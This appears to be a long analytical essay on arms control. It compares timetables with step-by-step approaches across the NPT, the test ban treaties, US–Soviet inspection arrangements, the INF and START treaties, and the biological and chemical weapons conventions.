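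Instead, in May 1995, the members extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In exchange, the nuclear powers accepted political commitments, including stronger review conferences every five years, a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and three promises on disarmament. They would complete a comprehensive test ban "no later than 1996". They would seek the "immediate commencement and early conclusion" of talks on a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in weapons. They would also make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals, with elimination as the ultimate goal.

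A permanent treaty did have advantages. If countries had expected the NPT to lapse in 2020, some might have started to prepare for the day their neighbours were free to build a bomb. But the extension took effect at once, while the promises made in exchange for it were to be kept later, and only the promise of a test ban had a date.

### The test ban that met its deadline

Talks on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty had begun in the Conference on Disarmament in January 1994. Governments had set the 1996 deadline themselves. Fearon found such deadlines largely useless in trade talks, but two other pressures reinforced this one. Under a law that the US Congress passed in 1992, American tests had to end after September 1996 unless another country tested. The non-nuclear states had also just agreed to make the NPT permanent in return for the promise to finish by 1996, and breaking that promise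 within a year would have been embarrassing.

China and France rushed to test nuclear weapons before the ban. China tested within days of the 1995 conference and continued until 29 July 1996. France resumed testing in September 1995 and completed six tests by the following January. Both governments then stopped testing and signed the treaty.

By the spring of 1996 the draft was still full of brackets around disputed wording. In May Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chair, proposed his own text without brackets, and he made only limited changes to it after that. It banned all nuclear explosions, however small, and provided for 321 monitoring stations to detect tremors and sound waves and sample the air for radioactive particles, with 16 laboratories to analyse the samples. Inspectors could visit a suspicious site if 30 of the 51 members of an executive council agreed.

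India announced in June that it would not sign. It had asked for the treaty to commit the nuclear powers to eliminating their weapons within a fixed period, but the text mentioned elimination only in the preamble, as an "ultimate goal". India also objected that the treaty allowed computer simulations and laboratory experiments, which would help the countries that already had data from hundreds of explosions. Indian officials cited national security as well, with a nuclear-armed China to the north and a Pakistani weapons programme to the west. India would probably have wanted to keep its option to test even if the treaty had included a timetable, so it is hard to know whether one would have changed its mind.

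The rule for entry into force made this refusal far more damaging. The treaty becomes binding only when 44 named states have ratified it. All 44 had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the final talks. Britain, Russia and China insisted on including India because they didn't want to give up testing while India remained free to test. India objected to other governments making the treaty depend on its signature, and in August it blocked consensus in Geneva. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, where a majority was enough. The Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3 on 10 September, and it opened for signature two weeks later.

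A little arithmetic shows how demanding the rule is. Suppose that each of the 44 states has a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others. The chance that they all do is

0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 0.10,

while the chance that at least 40 of them do is about 93%. Real governments don't decide independently, which makes the calculation only a rough guide. Pakistan, for one, has watched India closely. And a ban without India might have been worth much less to China. But by requiring every one of the 44 to ratify, the negotiators gave each a veto that no later conference of the parties could remove.

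India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, by 51 to 48. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position. Nearly 180 states have ratified, but nine of the 44 whose ratification is required have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India's refusal is only one of several obstacles. If the treaty had simply required sixty ratifications, it would have entered into force in the early 2000s, though without several of the states that matter most.

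The deadline still achieved a good deal. It produced a finished text while all five nuclear powers were willing to sign. Agreement would have been much harder two years later, after the South Asian tests. The deadline probably also helped to end testing in France and China, although the other three had already stopped. Most of the monitoring network is running, and it detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. North Korea is the only country known to have tested since 1998. But on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, and the deadline gave governments no reason to ratify once they had signed. It also left little time to negotiate a rule for entry into force that would be harder to block.

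The promised ban on producing fissile material came from the same 1995 conference and went to the same Geneva forum, but it initially had no deadline, and the talks stalled. In 2000 states set a five-year target for it, and they still failed to start negotiating. A date seems to help when the main governments already want the agreement and have a rough text, but it didn't start negotiations on a ban that some of them didn't want to discuss.

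### The thirteen steps

At the 2000 review conference, all the parties accepted a list of practical steps towards disarmament, which is printed in full in Acronym Institute's *NPT Review Conference 2000, Final Document (excerpts)* (2000). According to Acronym Institute's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the five nuclear powers had negotiated the list with the New Agenda countries, a group of non-nuclear states from several continents. Johnson (2000), in *NPT 2000*, described it as a way to fulfil the 1995 pledge of systematic and progressive efforts. Progress on most of the steps has been poor.

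| Step | What became of it |
|---|---|
| 1. Bring the test ban treaty into force early | Not in force; nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing |
| 2. No tests in the meantime | Only North Korea is known to have tested since 2000 |
| 3. A fissile material treaty within five years | Negotiations had not begun by 2005, and the Geneva forum has remained deadlocked since |
| 4. A body on nuclear disarmament in the Conference on Disarmament | Created in 2018, for discussion only |
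| 5. Make cuts irreversible | The US–Russian treaty of 2002 let both sides store the warheads they removed |
| 6. An "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate arsenals | Repeated in 2010, still without a date |
| 7. START II, START III and the treaty limiting missile defences | The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002; START II never took effect and START III never materialised |
| 8. US–Russian–UN inspection of surplus weapons material | Experts developed the methods by 2002, but the governments never used them |
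| 9. Unilateral cuts, openness and a smaller role for nuclear weapons | Mixed; Britain made cuts, then raised its warhead ceiling in 2021 |
| 10. Put surplus material permanently out of military use | The US–Russian plutonium agreement of 2000 stalled, and Russia suspended it in 2016 |
| 11. Reaffirm general and complete disarmament as the final aim | Done by adopting the list |
| 12. Regular reports on Article VI | Partly done; the five powers filed reports in a common format in 2014 |
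| 13. Better ways to verify disarmament | Research continues, including joint exercises by Britain and Norway |

Only one of the thirteen steps, the fissile material treaty, had a target date. Most of the progress has been in reporting, research and restraint in nuclear testing, which require the nuclear powers to give up little that they still want.

This was not a fair test of the step-by-step approach in the sense used here, because the parties did not arrange the thirteen steps so that states would check one before agreeing to the next. The steps were a list of political commitments, several too vague to verify, and the parties made no plan for what would happen if one failed. When the United States abandoned the missile defence treaty, for instance, the list did not provide for any response. A real sequence would have needed agreed evidence that each step was complete.

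The 2010 review conference tried again with 64 actions. DFAT's *2010 NPT Review Conference 64-Point Action Plan* (2010) shows that they included another request for the Geneva body described in step 4. The next three conferences, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended without an agreed outcome.

The 2026 conference ended on 22 May. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and did not put his fourth draft forward for adoption. The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States insisted on criticising Iran, while Iran rejected the sentence and wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

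*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) argued that a single regional issue had caused all three conferences to fail and that future ones shouldn't focus on such disputes. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blamed the five nuclear powers for resisting serious talks on disarmament. The successive drafts partly support both explanations. Iran was the immediate cause of the failure, but the disarmament section had already lost most of its substance.

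The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes the deletions. The drafters removed language on the urgency of disarmament, a halt to fissile material production, and a successor to New START. That treaty, the last to limit American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February. They also cut the principle that the indefinite extension of the NPT, agreed 31 years earlier, does not mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. Instead, they expanded the passages on crisis communications, military contacts and other confidence-building measures. They also dropped a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, six months before Trump and Xi agreed on a human role in military decisions that use AI.

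The delegates had moved a long way towards the smallest possible steps and still couldn't agree. Under a consensus rule, a modest text is no easier to pass if one state insists on adding wording about a dispute that another state can't accept. The treaty remains in force, and the next conference is due in 2031.

### Do the vision and the steps need each other?

In a January 2007 *Wall Street Journal* article, *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, four former American officials tried to settle the argument between timetables and steps. George Shultz and Henry Kissinger had been secretaries of state, William Perry had been secretary of defence, and Sam Nunn had chaired the Senate's armed services committee. They called for abolition as a goal but set no date, and listed steps such as longer warning times, ratification of the test ban and an end to producing fissile material. They wrote, "Without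 the bold vision, the actions will not be perceived as fair or urgent," and added that without the actions, the vision would not seem realistic.

Some evidence supports this. President Barack Obama adopted the goal in Prague in April 2009. A year later he and the Russian president signed New START, and in May 2010 the NPT parties agreed on their 64 actions, after the previous review conference had failed. The Informal Group on RGAP 88 said Obama had created an opening by giving disarmament a higher profile. It also said that the nuclear powers, which had previously supported only the step-by-step approach, now accepted language about a framework for a world without nuclear weapons.

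But both governments also needed New START, whether or not they believed in abolition, because the previous treaty and its inspections expired in December 2009. To win the Senate's consent, the Obama administration promised more than $80 billion over ten years for the American nuclear weapons complex. The Senate never voted on the test ban again. The vision of abolition may well have made New START easier to achieve, but it did not bring about the other measures on the list.

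India rejected the test ban in 1996 as an unequal measure, which fits the 2007 article's point about fairness. The rejection also reveals a gap in the article's argument. The treaty mentioned the elimination of nuclear weapons, and India refused it because that goal had no timetable. A goal without a date can reassure people who already trust the nuclear powers, but states that don't trust them will ask when disarmament will happen, and the 2007 article set no date.

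The opposite view is that talk of abolition distracts governments from useful work. Harold Brown, a former US defence secretary, and John Deutch, a former director of the CIA, made this case in *The Nuclear Disarmament Fantasy* (2007), arguing that adopting the goal would not persuade would-be nuclear states to give up their programmes and could weaken the deterrence on which the United States and its allies relied. In 2009 the economist Thomas Schelling warned that in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, several countries would keep plans to rebuild them quickly, and any serious crisis could start a race to do so. His objection is to abolition itself, so better steps towards it wouldn't answer him. Even Kissinger later moved away from the position he had signed, as the Informal Group noted.

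The Conference on Disarmament seems at first to support the sceptics, because it hasn't concluded a treaty since its work on the test ban. In the late 1990s many developing countries wanted talks on phased elimination alongside talks on fissile material, and the Western nuclear powers refused. According to a United Nations background note (2000), the dispute in 2000 concerned "the pace, form and ultimate goal" of negotiations. Linking the two sets of talks helped to block the one on fissile material, which was the nearer-term step.

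Yet the deadlock continued when the demands changed. China tied the fissile material talks to talks on weapons in space, which the United States opposed. In 2009 the members finally agreed on a programme of work, but Pakistan stopped them from carrying it out because it feared that a ban on new production would preserve India's lead in existing stocks. Pakistan objected to the ban itself, and probably would have done so even if nobody had ever mentioned abolition. The demand for a disarmament timetable accounts for part of the early stalemate, but rivalries in space and South Asia explain more of what followed.

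Supporters of a direct route draw the opposite lesson. Barry Blechman, an American arms control analyst whom the Informal Group quoted, wrote in 2010 that "piecemeal control efforts will never work". New START has since ended without a successor, which strengthens his case. There were still 12,241 nuclear warheads in January 2025, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But step-by-step agreements had helped reduce that number from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, and no abolition timetable has produced a comparable reduction.

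### A ban without the states that have the bomb

In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons without waiting for the nuclear powers. The treaty bans developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. The conference could decide by vote, so no state could block the treaty by withholding consensus. It entered into force in January 2021, after fifty ratifications. The Toda Peace Institute's *The NPT and the Prohibition Treaty* (2018) describes it as an effort to implement Article VI of the NPT. The NPT does not forbid the five nuclear powers it recognises from keeping their weapons, but the new treaty would if they joined.

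A nuclear-armed state can join the treaty before or after destroying its weapons. If it joins before, it must take them out of service immediately and, within 60 days, submit a binding plan for eliminating them. The treaty left the deadline for elimination to the first meeting of its parties, which in 2022 chose ten years, with a possible extension of up to five. A state that hosts another country's nuclear weapons would have 90 days to get them removed.

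This uses dates more cleverly than the plans of 1986, 1988 and 1996 did. Each country's deadline is counted from when it joins, so it can't pass before anyone has accepted it, and nobody has to keep postponing the first phase. The duty has a legal deadline for completion, but the design gives a nuclear power no reason to join, and the parties still have to designate an international authority to verify the destruction.

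No nuclear-armed state has joined the ban, nor has any ally that relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence. Supporters hope the ban will gradually make the weapons less acceptable, including to banks, voters and military planners in countries that stay outside, though this could be hard to measure. Opponents say the treaty divides NPT members and draws attention away from practical measures, although most of the thirteen steps had stalled well before 2017. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's idea of starting with a few committed states doesn't help much here, because the committed states have no nuclear weapons to destroy.

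The treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026, six months after the NPT conference failed. Member states adopted a declaration rejecting nuclear deterrence and calling on all other states to join, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). The ten-year limit for destroying an arsenal has not yet begun for any state.

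## How the United States and the Soviet Union built up inspection

In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it offered to give them up on certain conditions. Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Harry Truman, presented the American plan at the United Nations on 14 June. An international authority would own or control every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and would inspect other nuclear activities. Once these controls worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

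Baruch had taken most of this from a report by two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. According to a history by OSTI, the technical information office of the US Department of Energy, Acheson and Lilienthal had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, with no veto in the Security Council to protect them.

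Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with disarmament first and inspection left to later talks. His convention would have banned atomic weapons and required states to destroy all of them, finished or unfinished, within three months, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021). This was a treaty with a fixed date, and only the United States had atomic weapons to destroy at the time.

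The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories to foreigners and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs, with no date for disposing of them. The United States would have given up its monopoly under the Soviet plan, with no way to check whether anyone was secretly building a bomb. Neither government changed its position. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Union abstained when the UN commission voted on Baruch's plan on 31 December, objecting that it did not prohibit the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

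The plan might have failed even with better drafting. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and American leaders saw their own bombs as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe. But a comprehensive scheme also meant that the two sides had to settle at the outset who would take the first risk. For the next forty years they mostly avoided that dispute by agreeing only on measures that needed no inspectors on Soviet soil.

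### A test ban without inspectors

The first attempt by the United States and the Soviet Union to limit nuclear testing had no treaty and no inspections. In March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. A moratorium began seven months later, after many hurried tests, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). It held for nearly three years while negotiators argued about how to verify a permanent ban, and collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

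Underground tests were the main difficulty. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year and the Soviet Union was offering three. Exempting underground tests from a ban also had drawbacks. James Goodby, a former American negotiator, recalls that Moscow expected the United States and Britain to have a technical advantage in underground testing, and that other countries could still develop a bomb that way.

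In July 1963 the negotiators exempted underground tests anyway and finished in less than two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could look for them from outside the other's territory. Declassified documents described in War on the Rocks show that Kennedy's officials were highly confident that the Soviet Union would violate the ban and worried that they might not detect it. They supported the treaty because they thought the United States would still benefit. So governments can sometimes accept weak verification if undetected cheating wouldn't do them much harm.

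The United States and the Soviet Union were able to agree on the partial test ban of 1963 because they set aside the goal of a complete ban. But both countries went on to conduct more tests underground than they had conducted in total before the treaty. The partial ban probably made a complete ban less urgent, since the fallout that had frightened the public largely disappeared, and much of the pressure for a complete ban went with it. The complete ban took another 33 years to negotiate.

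### What Kennedy's experiment proved

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni saw the events of 1963 as a trial of something close to Osgood's strategy of announced, reciprocal concessions. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), he traced what each side did after President Kennedy's speech at American University on 10 June. Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't. The Soviet authorities stopped jamming Western radio so that people could hear the speech, and printed the full text in *Pravda* and *Izvestia*, according to Russia Matters.

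More moves followed within days. Moscow stopped opposing a plan to send UN observers to Yemen, and Washington stopped opposing full status for Hungary's delegation at the UN. On 15 June the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June and the test ban in August. In October Kennedy approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union. An article on Etzioni's study in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) pointed out that many of these gestures affected the mood more than the military balance, and that neither side gave up any future option.

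By autumn the exchange was slowing. Etzioni blamed the approaching American election, objections from West Germany and a fear in Washington that public hopes were running too high. The Soviet Union had also begun to offer its own initiatives, which the Kennedy administration had to match or risk losing goodwill. According to an article from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, Etzioni missed the further reciprocal reductions that the two sides made under President Lyndon Johnson.

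It is much harder to show that the speech caused all this. Kennedy announced in the same speech that high-level talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow, so the two governments had agreed to them before the experiment started. His team had also consulted the Soviets informally beforehand, and Moscow had accepted the idea of a hotline in April. The Clinton St. Quarterly reports that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said he had not heard of Osgood's theory at the time and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. According to a note by the nonproliferation researcher Sarah Bidgood, a copy of Osgood's book is listed in Kennedy's papers, but only because a man in Michigan had sent it in.

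Other explanations fit the dates just as well. The New York Review of Books credited the treaty to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and to Khrushchev's need to escape the cost of the arms race. Historians reviewed by Wang (2020) point to the growing split between Moscow and Beijing, which Kennedy hoped to exploit. Still, Khrushchev told an American envoy that the speech was the best statement by any president in years, and the speech may well have led him to agree sooner. One episode with this many possible causes can't show that the method works in general.

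Bidgood thinks it worked a second time. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded in kind eight days later. Together they took thousands of weapons out of service, faster than a treaty would have allowed. But neither side could inspect the other, and outsiders still don't know whether Russia did everything it promised.

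### Ships, satellites and manoeuvres

The hotline of 1963, a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, placed no limits on either government, so there was nothing to verify. It was set up after the Cuban crisis, when some messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. The two governments first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, partly to explain what their fleets in the Mediterranean were doing.

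The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 regulated conduct for the first time. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The two navies agreed to keep their distance, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships, and to warn of dangerous exercises. The agreement did not limit the number of ships. A captain could see for himself whether the other side was complying, and officers from both navies met every year to go over complaints, even when relations were at their worst in the early 1980s.

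A day later, the two countries signed the SALT I agreements, the first limits on their strategic weapons. One was a treaty restricting missile defences. The other was a five-year interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and at sea. Each side checked the other's compliance with satellites and other equipment outside the other's territory, and both promised not to interfere with this equipment or hide weapons from it.

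The United States and the Soviet Union could limit only what they could check. They could count missile silos by satellite but couldn't see how many warheads were on each missile, so the agreement didn't restrict warheads. Both sides then fitted their missiles with several warheads each, and their strategic arsenals grew rapidly even though both largely observed the limits.

In Helsinki in 1975, 35 states from Europe and North America made a political commitment to give at least 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Inviting foreign observers was optional. The same states agreed to much stricter rules in the Stockholm document of September 1986, which was also a political commitment. They now had to give 42 days' notice of most exercises with at least 13,000 troops and invite observers to the larger ones. Any state that doubted another's compliance could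 demand an inspection on the ground or from the air. The other state could not refuse, but it did not have to accept more than three inspections a year. Inspectors could enter its territory within 36 hours of the request. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

### How the INF Treaty worked

Three months later, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all of both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty was legally binding and set several deadlines. According to its text in the Los Angeles Times (1987), each side had three years from entry into force to eliminate its longer-range missiles in this class and 18 months to eliminate its shorter-range ones, which it had to move to elimination sites in the first 90 days.

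The two sides eliminated the longer-range missiles in two phases. After 29 months, each side could keep at most enough of them to carry 200 warheads, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. Ballistic missiles could not make up a larger share of the remaining missiles than they had on 1 November 1987, so neither side could scrap its slow cruise missiles first and keep the fast ballistic ones until the end.

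To make this verifiable, each government first told the other how many missiles and launchers it had, where they were and what they looked like. It updated these figures every six months. Inspectors then checked the figures in five ways:

| Inspection | What the inspectors did |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Counted missiles and launchers at the listed sites, 30 to 90 days after entry into force |
| Elimination | Watched the other side burn, blow up, crush or cut up its missiles and launchers |
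| Close-out | Confirmed that a base had stopped all work on the banned missiles |
| Short-notice | Visited a current or former site within nine hours of naming it; 20 visits a year at first, later 15, then 10 |
| Factory gate | Watched around the clock what left one plant in each country, for up to 13 years |

The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted missile with a very similar first stage. Satellites couldn't reliably distinguish the two inside their canisters, so American inspectors lived beside the factory and examined what came out.

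The INF Treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988. Wolfgang Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* confirms that the two countries had destroyed everything the treaty required on schedule, by 1 June 1991. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* puts the total at 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. But each side could remove the nuclear explosive from a missile before destroying it, so the treaty did not eliminate any warheads.

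This is good evidence that binding dates and careful checking can support each other. The negotiators had already worked out in detail how to inspect compliance with the duties that had dates. The talks themselves had no deadline. They began in 1981 and stopped for more than a year after the Soviet delegation walked out in 1983.

### Earlier steps or a new Soviet leader

Supporters of the step-by-step approach can describe this history as a series of steps, from the hotline to satellites, then to observers at manoeuvres, and finally to inspectors at a missile factory. The dates partly support this account, since the Soviet Union agreed in Stockholm to inspections it could not refuse fifteen months before it signed the INF Treaty.

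But Soviet leaders had treated inspection on their territory as spying since the 1940s, and two decades of small steps did little to change their minds. Their position changed within two years of Gorbachev taking office in March 1985. The Stockholm talks had made little progress since opening in 1984, but they succeeded after he sent the chief of his general staff there to accept inspections. Stockholm and the INF Treaty therefore look more like two results of the same decision than cause and effect.

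The negotiating record compiled by the Aerospace Corporation (2021) shows how quickly the Soviet position changed under Gorbachev. At Reykjavik in October 1986, the Soviet side agreed in principle to intrusive on-site verification, and by July 1987 it had accepted data exchange, on-site inspection and observers at the destruction of missiles. The Americans had proposed inspections almost anywhere at short notice, but they narrowed their demands that summer after the Soviets had agreed to so much, partly because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to sensitive American sites.

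The growth of the arsenals is another problem for the step-by-step approach. The two countries had a little over 30,000 nuclear warheads between them when they installed the hotline in 1963. By the mid-1980s that number had roughly doubled, with nearly all of the increase on the Soviet side. The hotline and the naval rules were meant to prevent accidents, however, and nobody knows how large the arsenals would have been without SALT. Even so, a government that had taken all of these steps by 1975 was no closer to disarmament than it had been in 1963.

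By 1987 both governments had learned from the earlier measures how to define a launcher, which objects satellites could count and how to raise a complaint without causing a crisis. That experience helps explain why they needed only nine months to get from the American draft treaty in March to the signing in December. But they could not use it on Soviet territory until Moscow changed its policy.

START I, signed in July 1991, is the best example of one verified step leading to another. It borrowed its inspection system from the INF Treaty and extended it to long-range missiles and bombers. Its limits tightened in three stages over seven years, each with a deadline, ending at 6,000 warheads a side under its counting rules. Both countries met the final deadline in December 2001.

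### How the limits ended

The INF Treaty's ban had no expiry date, but its inspections ended in May 2001, after 13 years. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty prohibited. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, including that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The treaty provided a commission to discuss such disputes but no penalty for violations. The United States withdrew in August 2019, citing the Russian missile and China, which had never been a party and had built many missiles of this range. Inspectors with access only to the old listed sites might not have found the new Russian missile. Without any inspections, though, the United States relied on intelligence it was reluctant to publish, and Russia could deny the charge.

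Expiry caused more trouble for the strategic treaties. START I lapsed in December 2009, and inspections stopped until New START entered into force fourteen months later. That treaty allowed each side 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments extended it for five years in 2021, two days before it was due to expire, and its text allowed no further extension.

Inspections ended in 2020, well before the treaty's limits expired, because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, objecting to American inspections of nuclear sites during the confrontation over Ukraine. Russia also stopped sending the required data, although both sides said they were still observing the numerical limits.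 For the treaty's last three years, each government therefore relied largely on the other's word and on satellites and other intelligence.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to respect its limits for another year if the United States did so too, but President Trump did not take up the offer. The United States and the Soviet Union had done something similar in 1977, when the SALT I freeze ran out and both said they would keep observing it while they negotiated a successor. The American case was that a treaty with Russia alone no longer made sense. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that New START left out Russia's tactical weapons and China's growing arsenal, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). That is a serious objection to a long-term treaty, but a much weaker one to keeping the limits for another year. Refusing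 even that until China joins is a form of linkage, and China has little reason to hurry, since it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia each have about 4,000.

Nothing has replaced the treaty. The Kremlin said in February that both sides saw a need to start talks quickly. Six months later, there was no dialogue and Moscow saw no point in making more proposals, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no time frame, and Putin acknowledged that their declaration was not binding, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*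 (2026) pointed out that the three countries had held a formal nuclear dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results.

Several of the smallest measures have outlived the verified limits. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, the United States and Russia still carry out many of their Cold War risk-reduction agreements. In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up risk-reduction centres, which operate around the clock. On 11 September 2001, American officials used theirs to assure the Kremlin that the US alert was not aimed at Russia. Such arrangements last partly because they require little of either government, which is also why they did nothing to stop the arsenals from growing.

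China has almost no agreements of this kind with the United States. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests starting with advance notice of missile launches, and perhaps later adding a voluntary ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each of the three powers. China might accept the ceiling because it would probably stay below it anyway, but the think tank warns that the ceiling could be unstable without formal verification.

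## Biological and chemical weapons and the difference that inspectors and dates made

The Biological Weapons Convention, agreed in 1972, gave its parties nine months to get rid of their stocks and provided no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, agreed twenty years later, gave them ten years and sent inspectors to watch the destruction. The two bans overlap, since both cover toxins (poisons that living things produce). Comparing them is therefore one of the better ways to find out what dates and inspectors each contribute.

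### Why biological weapons came first

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and for most of the 1960s diplomats discussed the two together. In 1969 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. Armies had used gas on a huge scale in the First World War and still kept large stocks, which the main powers would not give up without inspecting each other. Biological weapons were slow, hard to control and almost untried in battle. Supporters of a separate treaty thought a state would gain little by secretly keeping some, so a ban could work without inspection. Inspection would also have been difficult, because a laboratory can make vaccines and weapons with much the same equipment.

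President Richard Nixon advanced the idea in November 1969 by ending the American biological weapons programme without asking for anything in return. Three months later he gave up toxin weapons too and confined military work to defensive research, according to the ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention*.

Until March 1971, the Soviet Union and its allies opposed negotiating a ban on biological weapons separately from one on chemical weapons. Like many non-aligned countries, they worried that a separate ban would reduce the pressure to deal with chemical weapons. Article IX of the convention was meant to reassure them. It commits every party to continue negotiating on chemical weapons "in good faith with a view to reaching early agreement", according to the text published by NTI. Like the disarmament article of the NPT, it sets no date.

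The chemical talks took another twenty years. Article IX kept the subject on the agenda in Geneva, but later events probably did more to produce a treaty. In the 1980s Iraq used gas against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians, and Gorbachev accepted inspections on Soviet territory. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped the American demand to keep a small reserve of chemical weapons until every state able to make them had joined. The negotiators then set 1992 as their target for finishing and met it.

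There is little sign that banning biological weapons first delayed the ban on chemical weapons. The chemical talks were stuck on inspection, which would have held up a joint treaty as well, and governments might then have had no ban on biological weapons until the 1990s. However, nobody could check compliance with the ban they got in 1972.

### The secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force on 26 March 1975 and gave its first parties nine months, until 26 December, to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States each had a veto. France had abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the text, partly because it thought the international controls inadequate, and China called the convention a "sham".

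The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, then broke it with a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that worked with military laboratories to turn anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for years over whether to believe them. The West had no well-placed witness until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

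Every party had a legal duty to be free of biological weapons after the deadline of December 1975. But other governments had no agreed way to check whether a party had complied.

Even limited visits might have helped. In January 1991 American and British experts toured four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts restricted what they could see, but the experts still left convinced that the programme was offensive. In 1992 the American, British and Russian governments agreed on further visits, but Russia kept its military laboratories closed, and the arrangement had gradually lapsed by the mid-1990s.

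### Voluntary returns and a failed protocol

In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information every year on relevant laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease and similar matters. These confidence-building measures have never had full participation. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) reports 106 returns in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 101 by mid-August 2025. The convention had 189 parties in 2025, so even the highest of these counts is about 60% of the membership.

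The returns also contain too little detail to show whether a state is complying. The Soviet Union submitted its first in 1987, while Biopreparat was still operating. *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists further weaknesses, including doubts about accuracy, a lack of analysis and restricted access to many of the returns.

CBW Events reported that some governments see voluntary measures like these as a way to test ideas for a later inspection system, while others see them as a distraction from negotiating one. Nearly forty years of returns have not led to inspections, which gives the second view some support. But governments did try to negotiate an inspection system during that time, and the attempt failed for reasons that had little to do with the returns.

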